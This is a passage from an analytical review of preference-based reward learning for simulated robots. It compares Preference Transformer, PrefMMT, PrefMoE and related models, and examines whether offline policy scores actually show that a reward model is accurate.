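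A clip's weighted score and the plain sum of its rewards can rank clips differently. In a made-up three-step example, clip A has rewards of 1, 1 and 4 with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so it scores 3.4. Clip B has a reward of 3 at every step, so it scores 3 whatever its weights. The model therefore predicts that 60% of people prefer clip A. But the plain sum is 6 for clip A and 9 for clip B, so a policy trained on these rewards without discounting would favour clip B. A test of preference accuracy would not reveal this disagreement, because it uses the weighted scores.

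Each reward also depends on a limited history. To score a step during policy training, Kim and colleagues give the model a window of the most recent $H$ steps and keep only the reward for the last one. In their experiments, the window covered 100 steps, or three seconds. A robot that picked up the key 101 steps before reaching the door would get the same reward as one that never had it, if nothing else in the window differed. An LSTM that updates its hidden state from the start of the attempt has no fixed cut-off, but it must be trained to retain the right information.

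The policy in the main experiments received only the current state, so it could not use the history on which its reward depended. Kim and colleagues also tested adding the previous step's predicted reward to the policy's input. The average score fell from 49.4 to 37.8 on maze tasks and from 83.7 to 76.9 on walking and hopping tasks. They suspect that the learning algorithm's settings suited a policy without history. A single previous reward also contains very little information about what has happened.

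### Results with labels from experts

Kim and colleagues compared their model with a feed-forward network and with an LSTM based on the best design from Early and colleagues. Kim's team labelled 100 to 1,000 comparisons per dataset themselves. They then trained every policy offline with Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), which avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the recordings.

The table shows averages over eight runs. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. On the AntMaze and locomotion tasks, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The robot-arm figures are success rates in lifting a cube or moving a can.

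| Reward used for training | AntMaze | Locomotion | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| LSTM | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |
| Task's own reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |

The transformer had the best average of the three learned rewards in each group. Its margin on the robot-arm tasks was small compared with the variation between runs. Much of its lead on locomotion came from one dataset, *hopper-medium-replay*, which contains the practice attempts of a partly trained one-legged robot. The transformer scored 84.5 on this dataset, and the feed-forward network scored 11.6. Without it, the locomotion averages are 83.5 for the transformer and 79.4 for the feed-forward network.

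The transformer's lead on AntMaze is more consistent, but it does not show that people's choices depend on history. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with scripted labels based on a Markovian reward. History could not have affected these labels, yet the transformer scored 50.0 on AntMaze, against 26.3 for the feed-forward network and 39.0 for the LSTM. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to history produces a better-shaped reward, which guides the policy more effectively towards the goal. On locomotion with scripted labels, the LSTM led with 85.6, and the other two scored about 80.

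Not all of their examples of people disagreeing with the program require history either. In one, the program preferred the clip in which the robot was closer to the goal but lying on its back, while a person chose the other clip. The robot's orientation is part of its current state, so a feed-forward network could learn to penalise lying on its back.

A better case for memory is a task in which a simulated one-legged robot had to do two backflips in a single jump, because the reward has to reflect how many times the robot has already turned. The robot learned the double backflip from 300 human comparisons with the transformer, but failed with a feed-forward reward. This is only one task, but it clearly requires history.

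### Results with labels from crowd workers

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison between feed-forward and transformer rewards with many more labels. They hired about 100 crowd workers aged 18 to 45 with no experience in reinforcement learning or robotics. Each worker received written criteria and five examples that experts had labelled and explained. The researchers included some pairs that experts had already labelled, discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold, and revised the instructions when they noticed common problems.

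The workers compared 2,000 pairs of clips for each dataset. Clips of the walking robots lasted 200 steps, or four seconds. Workers were told to prefer a robot that walked normally to one that was about to fall, even if the second had travelled further. If both walked normally, they were to choose the one that travelled further. If neither did, they were to choose the one that kept a normal posture for longer or travelled further. A Markovian reward can express much of this, since time upright and distance both add up step by step. Clear instructions may therefore have made the labels easier for a feed-forward network to fit.

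Yuan and colleagues trained policies with three offline algorithms: IQL, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) and TD3BC. CQL lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the recordings, and TD3BC penalises departures from the recorded actions. Each cell in the table gives the average score with the feed-forward reward, then with the transformer reward. In the hand tasks, a simulated robot hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail.

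| Algorithm | Locomotion | AntMaze | Hand manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.3 / 69.1 | 55.9 / 56.1 | 49.3 / 54.1 |
| CQL | 50.1 / 55.7 | 37.1 / 50.1 | 40.2 / 42.2 |
| TD3BC | 51.9 / 71.8 | 23.8 / 25.4 | 1.8 / 5.6 |

The transformer's large advantage disappeared under IQL, the algorithm that Kim and colleagues had used. The transformer did better than the feed-forward network on only 13 of the 24 datasets. Its lead on hand manipulation came mostly from one dataset of expert hammering. The feed-forward network averaged 91 there with a standard deviation of 62 over three runs, which is consistent with two good runs and one failure. Without that dataset, the transformer averaged 45.0 and the feed-forward network 44.1.

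On AntMaze, the gap closed because the feed-forward reward improved. Across the same four medium and large mazes, the transformer averaged 49.4 in the first study and 51.1 in the second, while the feed-forward network rose from 20.2 to 51.7. The second study had 20 times as many comparisons for the medium mazes and twice as many for the large ones, and its clips had twice as many steps. It also averaged three feed-forward networks but used a single transformer. Any of these changes could have helped, and the results do not show which ones did.

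The locomotion average under IQL again depends on hopper-medium-replay. That dataset gave the transformer most of its locomotion lead in the other study, but here it puts the transformer behind. The feed-forward reward scored 87.1 on it and the transformer 22.7. Without it, the transformer has the higher locomotion average, 74.9 to 71.6.

Changing the algorithm also reverses the result on this dataset. With the same crowd labels, the transformer scored 53.0 and the feed-forward reward 1.8 under CQL, and 41.4 and 25.8 under TD3BC. A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons does not depend on which algorithm later trains the policy, so these reversals cannot all reflect differences in accuracy. The choice of pairs also affects the score. In a separate test with 100 comparisons, the feed-forward reward scored 42.8 when Yuan and colleagues chose the pairs at random and 63.3 when they chose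 pairs on which several reward models disagreed.

The transformer's advantage is broader under the other two algorithms, with better scores on 17 of the 24 datasets under each. Under CQL, its locomotion lead comes entirely from hopper-medium-replay, but it did better on five of the six mazes. Under TD3BC, its locomotion lead is large even without that dataset, at 75.6 to 55.1. The other TD3BC averages are not very informative, because the algorithm scored close to zero on the medium and large mazes and most hand tasks with either reward. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the transformer is more stable and better on average, especially when the task's own reward is sparse. They suggest that its ability to pick out key events matches human judgement more closely.

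### Newer comparisons and the missing accuracy figures

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, used the same crowd labels for locomotion and mazes, trained with IQL and averaged five runs. It compared two kinds of step-by-step reward with PrefMMT, a transformer that processes states and actions separately, and with its own model, which blends the scores of several such networks. Its model had the best average in every group of tasks, but no method was best on every task.

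They found that the step-by-step rewards did poorly on recordings from a robot's training, which range from near-random to near-expert movement. Their explanation is that a burst of speed can look good at a single step and still lead to a fall. By contrast, in the Uni-RLHF results under the same algorithm, the feed-forward reward beat the transformer on two of the three datasets of this kind. The newer models also changed how the network combines states and actions, so their advantage does not come purely from using history.

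None of these score tables measures preference accuracy, and Kim and colleagues report no accuracy on held-out comparisons. They did compare videos of the trained maze robots without knowing which reward each had been trained on, and preferred the robots trained with the transformer. This is evidence about the policies, and the judges were the same people who had supplied the labels. Uni-RLHF reports high and stable prediction accuracy on four locomotion datasets, but uses policy scores to argue for the transformer. A higher score can come from more accurate predictions or from a reward that is easier to learn from, and offline training can sometimes do well even with a wrong reward.

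Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, measured more directly how closely the rewards correlated with the task's own reward at each step. They added errors to up to 40% of the labels in human comparisons and included the Preference Transformer among their baselines. Their own model also processes sequences with a transformer, but it does not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. It learns a summary of all the preferred segments and rewards behaviour that resembles it. Its rewards correlated better with the task's reward than the baselines' did at every error rate. Policies trained on its rewards kept stable scores with up to 20% of labels wrong, while individual baselines lost up to 73% on some datasets. How a sequence model learns from comparisons may therefore matter as much as its access to the whole sequence.

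## Does modelling states and actions separately help?

A robot's recording contains the situation at each moment and the command the robot gave. In *PrefMMT*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a reward model that processes these two kinds of data separately before combining them, which is why they call it "multimodal". The word usually refers to inputs such as images and text. In *PRIMT* (2025), from the same research group, it refers to feedback from both vision and language models.

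The argument for two streams is that how people judge an action may depend on the situation. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, people watching a robot move an object may prefer a smooth arc if the object is fragile but accept a direct path if it is sturdy. Similarly, a grip firm enough for a full can would crush an egg.

A reward that scores the situation and the action separately and adds the results, $r = f(s) + g(a)$, cannot express this. It would need $g(\text{light})$ to be higher than $g(\text{firm})$ if people prefer a light grip on the egg, but lower if they prefer a firm grip on the can. The reward model therefore has to combine the two inputs in some other way.

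Older reward models can already relate states to actions. A feed-forward network receives the state and action together and can learn any relation between them within one step. The Preference Transformer gives each state and each action its own place in the sequence, so its attention layers can link them. It is still unclear whether processing states and actions separately makes these relations easier to learn from a few comparisons.

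### How PrefMMT scores a segment

PrefMMT first splits a segment into its states $s_1, \ldots, s_T$ and its actions $a_1, \ldots, a_T$. Each sequence then passes through its own intra-modal encoder, a three-layer transformer with causal attention.

The next stage combines the streams through *cross-attention*, in which one stream determines how much weight each step of the other receives. For the action at step $t$, the network calculates a vector $q_t$ from the action stream, and vectors $k_i$ and $v_i$ from the state stream for every step $i$ up to $t$. The output is a weighted sum over the states:

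$$z_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{ti}\, v_i \qquad \alpha_{ti} = \frac{e^{\langle q_t, k_i\rangle/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{\langle q_t, k_j\rangle/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors. Suppose the robot closes its gripper at step 3, and only the state at step 1 contains a clear reading of the egg. If the three exponents are 2, 0 and 0, the first state receives about 79% of the weight and the other two about 11% each, so the score for closing the gripper depends mainly on the egg. In a second cross-attention layer, each state draws on the actions so far.

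After further processing, the network averages the two outputs into one reward $\hat r_t$ per step. The segment's score is the unweighted sum of these rewards, so PrefMMT avoids the Preference Transformer's mismatch between weighted scores and unweighted rewards. Like the Preference Transformer, it computes each step's reward during policy training from the most recent $T$ steps.

### Results with 100 comparisons per task

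Zhao and colleagues tested PrefMMT on 12 simulated tasks with 100 human comparisons each. They reused Kim and colleagues' labels from the Preference Transformer study for the locomotion and maze tasks, and collected new labels for four robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as opening a drawer and closing a window. They trained every reward-based policy offline with IQL and averaged the results over five runs.

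The table shows the average scores, with success rates in percent for Meta-World. The two reduced versions of PrefMMT each lack one stage.

| Reward used for training | Locomotion | AntMaze | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 69.5 | 17.3 | 63.3 |
| LSTM | 66.9 | 9.4 | 62.4 |
| Preference Transformer | 83.0 | 41.1 | 62.3 |
| PrefMMT without cross-attention | 71.3 | 37.8 | 62.5 |
| PrefMMT without separate encoders | 78.4 | 37.9 | 62.2 |
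| PrefMMT | 88.3 | 56.4 | 73.1 |
| Task's own reward | 76.0 | 48.8 | 62.6 |

PrefMMT had the best average in each group and the best score on 8 of the 12 tasks. Its lead was clearest in the two large mazes, where it scored 41.0 and 38.6, against 18.2 and 16.7 for the Preference Transformer. Its locomotion lead came mostly from hopper-medium-replay, which also had the largest effect on earlier comparisons. Without that dataset, PrefMMT averaged 89.5 and the Preference Transformer 87.6.

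Agents trained with PrefMMT also outscored agents trained on the task's own reward in all three groups, which can happen in offline training even when a reward is inaccurate. The AntMaze result depends on a low score for the task's own reward. Kim and colleagues got 58.8 from that reward with the same algorithm and the same four datasets, above PrefMMT's 56.4.

On Meta-World, the plain feed-forward model did as well as the Preference Transformer, so access to the whole sequence did not help there. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that policies trained on Preference Transformer rewards performed worse than those trained on feed-forward rewards. It plots both rewards over a 712-step attempt by the one-legged hopper. The feed-forward reward tracked the robot's jumps, landings and fall, while the transformer's reward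 hardly responded to them and repeated every 200 steps for most of the attempt.

The results for the reduced versions of PrefMMT are harder to explain. Without cross-attention, it averages the outputs of a state network and an action network, which amounts to the additive reward that fails on the egg and the can. On Meta-World this version matched the feed-forward model, though it might be expected to do badly. The version without separate encoders did too. Neither stage helped on its own, but together they added about 10 points.

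Zhao and colleagues conclude that the stages complement each other, but the full network may have done better because it is larger. Removing a stage also removes layers, and the published Preference Transformer has only one causal layer. Kim and colleagues noted that more layers and longer training could improve that model. The comparison does not include a single-stream transformer as large as PrefMMT, which would be a fair control.

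The tasks are also a weak test of the original argument. None of them varies how fragile an object is. The labelers watched videos, so they saw the movement but not the commands or forces that produced it. The state stream also contains much of that movement, since states in the locomotion tasks include velocities.

Zhao and colleagues also tested CPL, which trains a policy directly on comparisons without a reward model. It averaged 71.9 on locomotion, 28.1 on AntMaze and 37.6 on Meta-World. However, they removed CPL's pretraining stage to give every method the same information, and they used 100 human labels, while the original CPL experiments used thousands of artificial ones. The results show that this reduced version struggles with few labels, but not that reward models are better in general.

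### Separate encoders without the transformer

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, tested separate encoders in a much simpler, feed-forward reward model. They gave the state and the action one small encoder each and joined the outputs before the remaining layers. They trained policies online on scripted labels, with ten runs per condition.

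They also tested a version whose combined representation had to predict the next state. This extra training needs no labels, so it can use every step the robot has recorded. The table shows scores relative to a policy trained on the task's own reward, averaged over training.

| Task and number of labels | Joint input | Separate encoders | Separate encoders and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking, 500 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
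| Four-legged walking, 500 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.10 |
| Button press, 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Sweep into, 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that separate encoders make no meaningful difference and that the benefit comes from learning how actions change states. The results on the walking tasks support this. As a check, the researchers also trained the networks on altered copies of the same camera images, a task that involves no actions. On two-legged walking from images with 500 labels, this training raised the score from 0.11 to 0.24, while training to predict the next state raised it to nearly 0.6.

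The robot-arm tasks do not fit their conclusion as well. With 2,500 scripted labels, separate encoders alone raised the scores for pressing a button and for sweeping an object into a hole, and adding prediction did not help further. The gains shrank or disappeared with 20,000 labels. PrefMMT also improved on the Preference Transformer in both tasks, so separate encoding may help with manipulation when labels are scarce. However, two tasks with large variation between runs are weak evidence, and 2,500 labels is still 25 times as many as PrefMMT had.

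### How well PrefMMT agrees with people

Nearly all the evidence for PrefMMT comes from policy scores. Zhao and colleagues checked its predictions against people's choices on 50 unseen pairs of trajectories, but only for the four tasks on which another reward model had produced a higher-scoring policy. On all four tasks, PrefMMT's predictions correlated better with people's choices than the other model's did.

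The policies may have been equally good on these four tasks, because the differences in score were small. They were 1 point or less on three tasks and 3.5 points on the fourth, where the standard deviation between PrefMMT's runs was 6.2. The results therefore don't clearly show higher accuracy going with lower scores, which would be an example of the mismatch between accuracy and policy quality.

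Fifty pairs also give only a rough estimate of accuracy. A model that gets 40 of them right has a measured accuracy of 80%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The correlation has a further problem if Zhao and colleagues calculated it from the codes shown with their results (1 for the first trajectory, 0 for the second and −1 for undecided). An undecided answer favours neither trajectory, but on that scale it is closer to choosing the second than to choosing the first.

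No such check exists for the eight tasks where PrefMMT had the best policy, so its large lead in the mazes may not reflect better predictions.

### Several experts for annotators who differ

PrefMoE, a 2026 model by Yuan and colleagues, extends PrefMMT to labels from many people. They argue that annotators mostly agree on whether a robot made progress but differ on how to weigh qualities such as smoothness and efficiency. PrefMoE therefore has four versions of the cross-attention stage, called experts, which share the two stream encoders.

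A small network, the router, receives a summary of the whole segment and gives each expert a weight $g_k(\sigma)$. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The reward for each step is the weighted average of the experts' rewards:

$$\hat r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\, \hat r_t^{\,k}$$

If one expert gives a step a reward of 2 and the others give it 0, the step's reward is 1.4 when the first expert's weight is 0.7 and 0.2 when its weight is 0.1. Training penalizes the model if some experts receive more weight than others on average across many segments. Without this penalty, the router soon sent everything to a single expert. With only one expert, the model is identical to PrefMMT.

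The router receives the segment but not the identity of the person who judged it, so when annotators split evenly over the two toast attempts, PrefMoE can only predict an even split, as any other Bradley–Terry model would. It can, however, learn to apply different standards to different kinds of behaviour. Yuan and colleagues suggest, for example, that one expert for the hopper came to specialise in stability and another in forward progress.

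The main test used crowd labels from Uni-RLHF and labels that ten annotators gave for five Meta-World tasks. Yuan and colleagues also included RIME, which they adapted to offline training. RIME trains several feed-forward networks and discards labels that are implausible given the networks' predictions.

| Reward used for training | Locomotion | AntMaze | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 60.7 | 25.6 | 62.7 |
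| RIME | 67.3 | 30.8 | 62.5 |
| PrefMMT | 77.4 | 48.6 | 73.4 |
| PrefMoE | 83.5 | 55.0 | 74.6 |

PrefMoE beat PrefMMT on all six locomotion datasets and in both mazes. On Meta-World, it scored higher on three tasks and lower on two, including door opening, where it was six points behind. The paper gives PrefMoE's locomotion average as 84.3, but the six locomotion scores it reports average 83.5.

Yuan and colleagues attribute PrefMoE's losses to annotators sharing the same criteria on those tasks, which leaves the router nothing to separate. They give the same explanation for a supposed PrefMMT win in the medium maze, but their own results show PrefMoE ahead there, 65.1 to 60.4, so the maze result is not strong support for their explanation.

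On the six datasets that both studies used, PrefMMT averaged 76.7 with 100 expert labels per task and 72.5 with 2,000 crowd labels. This suggests that 20 times as many labels may not make up for their lower quality, although the studies also differ in other ways, such as the length of the clips.

### Corrupted labels and larger groups of annotators

To test how labelling errors affect PrefMoE, Yuan and colleagues reversed a further 10%, 20% or 30% of the crowd's locomotion labels, leaving ties unchanged. For every additional 10%, the average score fell by about 6.8 points with PrefMMT, 3.4 with PrefMoE and 2.5 with RIME. PrefMMT started ahead of RIME, but at 30% it scored 57.0 to RIME's 59.8. PrefMoE kept 88% of its original score at that level and still scored about 14 points more than RIME.

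Random reversals are a mild kind of error, because they weaken preferences without changing their direction. If people choose a clip with probability $P$ and a share $p$ of the labels is reversed, the clip wins in the data with probability

$$P' = (1-p)P + p(1-P)$$

With $P = 0.73$ and $p = 0.3$, this gives 0.59. The best-fitting gap between the two scores shrinks from 1 to about 0.37, but the same clip still scores higher. With enough data, any of these models could still recover the right order. The mistakes do harm when there are too few labels to average them out.

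Yuan and colleagues suggest that the router sends pairs with corrupted labels to a general-purpose expert, which protects the other experts. But the router never receives the label, so it cannot directly distinguish reversed answers from correct ones. A simpler explanation is that averaging four experts cancels some of their individual errors. Giving every expert a fixed weight of one quarter would help separate the two explanations, but the published tests vary only the number of experts.

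An experiment that varied the number of annotators but not the number of comparisons gives better evidence that PrefMoE handles differences between people. With 10 annotators, PrefMoE and PrefMMT did about equally well on locomotion. As the number rose to 100, PrefMMT's scores fell sharply while PrefMoE's hardly changed. Yuan and colleagues would expect this if PrefMoE's experts capture different standards. But a larger group may also include more careless annotators, in which case PrefMoE's resistance to random errors would produce the same pattern.

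Yuan and colleagues also set aside 10% of the comparisons and kept the version of each reward model with the lowest loss on them, but did not report accuracy on these comparisons.

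## Do offline test scores show that a reward model is accurate?

Policies trained on PrefMMT's learned rewards scored higher than policies trained on the task's own reward, even though that reward defines the locomotion and maze scores. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that PrefMMT captures meaningful patterns in human preferences. It could also mean that offline scores depend only loosely on the reward used in training.

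Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training policies on recorded data with the rewards replaced by all zeros, by random numbers between 0 and 1, or by the true rewards with their signs reversed, which penalized the robot for moving forward. On many datasets, the policies still scored well on the real task.

### Scores with wrong rewards

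Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms: IQL, CQL, ATAC, PSPI and the Decision Transformer. They used 15 Meta-World tasks and 15 locomotion datasets, which cover three simulated bodies and range from random movement to expert running. In one of the clearest results, ATAC trained on recordings of a partly trained hopper scored 84.8 with the true reward, 94.0 with a reward of zero, 92.3 with random rewards and 91.5 with the reversed reward. The recordings averaged 44.3.

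The studies of reward-model architecture relied mainly on IQL. The table shows IQL's scores on six datasets, next to those of a policy that copies the recorded actions and ignores rewards. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, "medium-expert" adds expert recordings, and "medium-replay" contains attempts recorded during training.

| Dataset | Copying | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
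|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6 | 109.2 | 52.8 | 60.5 | 94.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 61.0 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 103.0 | 111.0 | 106.2 | 71.5 | 70.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 94.8 | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 92.9 | 96.8 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 89.3 |

On the medium hopper data, training with the reversed reward gave better results than training with the true one. The reward mattered much more on the medium-expert half-cheetah data, where training with the true reward scored 38 points higher than training with a reward of zero. Across the 15 Meta-World tasks, IQL's average success rate was 69% with the true reward, 70% with a reward of zero and 56% with the reversed reward, while copying the data averaged 71%.

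The hopper's low wrong-reward scores on the practice attempts are hard to interpret. For the hopper and walker, Li and colleagues left the steps in which the robot fell out of the wrong-reward data. When they removed the same steps but kept the true reward, IQL's score on the hopper's practice attempts dropped from 61.0 to 6.1, so the missing steps alone could explain the low wrong-reward scores. The half-cheetah results don't have this problem because the half-cheetah's attempts never end early.

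The policies trained on the wrong rewards also got a little information about the real task through tuning, because Li and colleagues tuned most of the algorithms separately for each reward and kept the settings with the best true score.

### Why a wrong reward can work

If an offline algorithm overestimates the value of an unrecorded action, it cannot correct the mistake by trying the action, and the policy may learn to choose it. Many offline algorithms therefore assign low values to anything missing from the recordings, an approach known as *pessimism*.

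The value of an action includes the rewards that come after it. Pessimism therefore also counts against a recorded action if it leads to unrecorded situations later. Li and colleagues call the resulting tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct". They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying within the recorded states and actions}$$

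Here $\tilde r$ is the reward in the data, which may be wrong, and $J_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ is the policy's average return under that reward. If every policy that meets the constraint is competent, even a useless reward produces a competent policy.

Longer recordings often show better behavior. A hopper's attempt ends when it falls, so the long recordings are the ones where it stayed upright. In the medium hopper data, an attempt's score is almost proportional to its length. A policy that stays in situations that were followed by many more steps in the recordings will therefore tend to keep hopping.

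Li and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a grid world that contains a key worth +1 and lava worth −1. A recording ended as soon as the agent touched the lava, or at a time limit if the agent reached neither object. An agent that reached the key could stay there forever. The researchers used an algorithm that starts from pessimistic values and subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an action that appears $n$ times in the data.

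A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why even the reversed reward works. Suppose the algorithm plans 20 steps ahead and counts −1 for every step without data:

- **Lava:** The agent touches it at step 3 and collects +1 under the reversed reward. The recording stops there, so the other 17 steps count −17, for a total of −16.
- **Wandering:** The recording runs out after 10 steps, and the 10 missing steps give a total of −10.
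- **Key:** The agent collects −1 but can stay at the key, so no steps are missing and the total is −1.

The key has the highest total even though the reward penalises it. In the actual experiment, all three wrong rewards produced the same successful policy, while copying the recordings failed.

The general theorem requires that the recordings include the states and actions the best policy would visit, and that the algorithm be pessimistic enough. The data must also have a *positive bias*, meaning that any policy that stays within the data and does nearly as well as possible on the wrong reward is also close to the best policy under the true reward. Under these and some technical conditions, the trained policy has low regret and rarely leaves the recorded data.

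Positive bias is the most demanding condition. Recordings of a perfect policy meet it, because a policy can stay within them only by acting perfectly. Varied recordings may not, because a policy can act badly and still stay within them. More diverse data can therefore make a policy more sensitive to mistakes in the reward.

Li and colleagues prove that ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms are pessimistic in the required sense, but IQL is not among them. IQL's results with zero reward have a simpler explanation. IQL trains its policy to copy recorded actions, and weights each one by $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$. The difference $Q-V$ estimates how much better the action is than what the data usually achieve from that state, and $\beta$ controls how strongly this difference affects the weight. If every reward is zero, $Q$ and $V$ are zero, so every action gets a weight of 1 and IQL copies the data. On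 the medium and medium-expert hopper data, IQL's zero-reward scores are within a point of the scores from copying.

### What a high score leaves open

A high offline score doesn't show that a reward model is accurate, because the score may come from good recordings or from the algorithm. On the medium hopper data, a reward model that had learned nothing could score about four points below the true reward. Scoring above the true reward doesn't prove accuracy either, since the reversed reward also did that.

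Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that on some datasets a policy can score well even when its reward carries no information. They trained policies on 17 datasets with the true reward, with zero, and with a constant equal to the average reward. On the medium hopper data, the returns were 1,152 with the true reward, 1,193 with the constant and 964 with zero, against 18 for a policy that moved at random. On a medium-sized maze where a ball has to reach a target, the true reward gave 134.6, and neither the constant nor zero gave more than 35. The maze recordings show the ball travelling to many different places, so copying them does not solve the task.

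When attempts can end early, even a constant reward can encourage useful behaviour, because a positive constant favours longer attempts. For a hopping robot, that means staying upright, which is a large part of the task.

Narrow data can also hide the benefits of a good reward model. If every recording of the toast robot showed it using its gripper fingers, a reward model that correctly scored the spatula higher could do little to change the policy. Li and colleagues warn that relabelling data with a different reward cannot easily correct biases in the recordings.

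The evidence for PrefMMT is mixed. By Li and colleagues' figures, copying would average about 51 on the four locomotion datasets that Zhao and colleagues used. All of the reward models in the PrefMMT study averaged at least 67 on those datasets, so they probably helped. But on the medium-expert hopper data, the reversed reward scored 94.5, higher than any of those reward models. The two studies used different settings, so this comparison is rough. Zhao and colleagues did not report scores for zero or random rewards, which would have shown directly whether the reward models helped.

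### Datasets on which the reward matters

In the PrefMMT study, reward models got very different AntMaze scores with the same data and algorithm. Good recordings cannot explain these differences, so the rewards must have affected the scores, but the scores alone do not show which reward best matched people's preferences.

In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built new datasets to make such differences visible. For their main tests, they used practice attempts from online training on eight Meta-World tasks, fitted each reward model to 500 scripted comparisons, and trained the policies with IQL.

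Their own method, LiRE, ranks clips in lists. It compares each new clip with one in the middle of a list, then repeats this in the better or worse half until it finds the clip's place. One list yields many pairs, including pairs that nobody compared directly. LiRE also replaces the exponentials in the Bradley–Terry formula with the summed rewards themselves, which widens the differences between high-scoring clips.

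The table shows success rates in percent on four of the tasks, and the average over all eight.

| Reward used for training | Box close | Button press from above | Lever pull | Drawer open | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 10.3 | 9.6 | 50.5 | 98.1 | 40.4 |
| Preference Transformer | 0.3 | 22.9 | 82.4 | 88.7 | 40.9 |
| LiRE | 51.5 | 67.2 | 95.7 | 99.4 | 74.8 |
| Task's own reward | 93.4 | 88.3 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 86.1 |

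On the box-closing task, a better reward raised the success rate from 10% to 52%, and LiRE reached 89% with 1,000 comparisons. Choi and colleagues also plotted the learned rewards for this task against the true ones. LiRE's matched more closely, so in this case the more accurate reward produced the better policy.

Li and colleagues also tested closing the box, and IQL succeeded 58% of the time with the true reward and 54% with a reward of zero. In their study, though, the recordings came from a scripted controller, with random noise added to most attempts. Whether we can learn anything about the reward from a score therefore depends on the recordings as well as the task.

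The Preference Transformer had no overall advantage over the feed-forward model on these datasets, but the scripted labels did not depend on history.

Even here, agents trained on a learned reward sometimes did better than agents trained on the true reward. On a version of the button task with a wall, agents trained with LiRE succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56% for those trained on the true reward. Choi and colleagues suggest that a learned reward can be more effective for training than the true one. This could also explain PrefMMT's scores.

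### What a fair test needs

The simplest check is to train policies on zero and random rewards with the same data, algorithm and amount of tuning. Shin and colleagues turned this into a rule for choosing datasets:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{J_{\text{true}} - \max(J_{\text{constant}}, J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}})}{J_{\text{true}} - \min(J_{\text{constant}}, J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}})}$$

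Here $J_{\text{random}}$ is the return of a policy that moves at random, and a negative result counts as zero. Degradation is 86% on the medium maze data and 0% on the medium hopper data. Only five of the 17 datasets reached the researchers' threshold of 20%. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the same principle and uses Choi and colleagues' Meta-World data because random and constant rewards fail on it.

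Baselines show whether the reward matters, but accuracy has to be measured separately on held-out comparisons. Zhou and Biyik (2026) measured it in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. They compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and used those estimates to choose the most informative comparisons. Each reward model learned from 60 scripted comparisons on each of 12 simulated tasks. They measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answers on unseen pairs, then trained policies with IQL and compared them with policies trained on the true reward.

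Over all tasks combined, policies trained on the learned rewards did as well as those trained on the true reward or slightly worse. The five methods differed in how well they predicted unseen comparisons, but their policies performed about equally well, so better prediction brought no clear gain. However, some of the tasks used hopper and walker recordings, on which even policies trained on wrong rewards can do well. Zhou and Biyik leave the link between reward learning and policy learning to future work.

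The policies were trained only offline, so the test doesn't cover what happens when a policy can move beyond the recordings. Online training allows this, which exposes the reward model to the distribution shift that staying within the data protects against.

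## How can an accurate reward model produce a failing policy?

A policy that can try new actions moves towards whatever behaviour the reward model scores highest, including behaviour that nobody has recorded or compared. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested policies trained on reward models with high preference accuracy. The reward models learned from tens of thousands of error-free comparisons and had every input that the true reward depended on, but the resulting policies still did far worse than policies trained on the true reward.

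### High accuracy and low success

The main experiment used three simulated tasks. In reaching, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In itch scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

For each task, Tien and colleagues took an expert policy and replaced 0% to 100% of its actions with random ones, in steps of 20%. This gave 324 attempts that varied widely in quality. A program compared every pair by true return, producing 52,326 comparisons. The test set contained 1,770 comparisons between 60 new attempts.

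Tien and colleagues then trained some policies on the learned reward and others on the true reward, each for a million steps of new trials. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the learned reward first and the true reward second. All policy results are averages over three runs.

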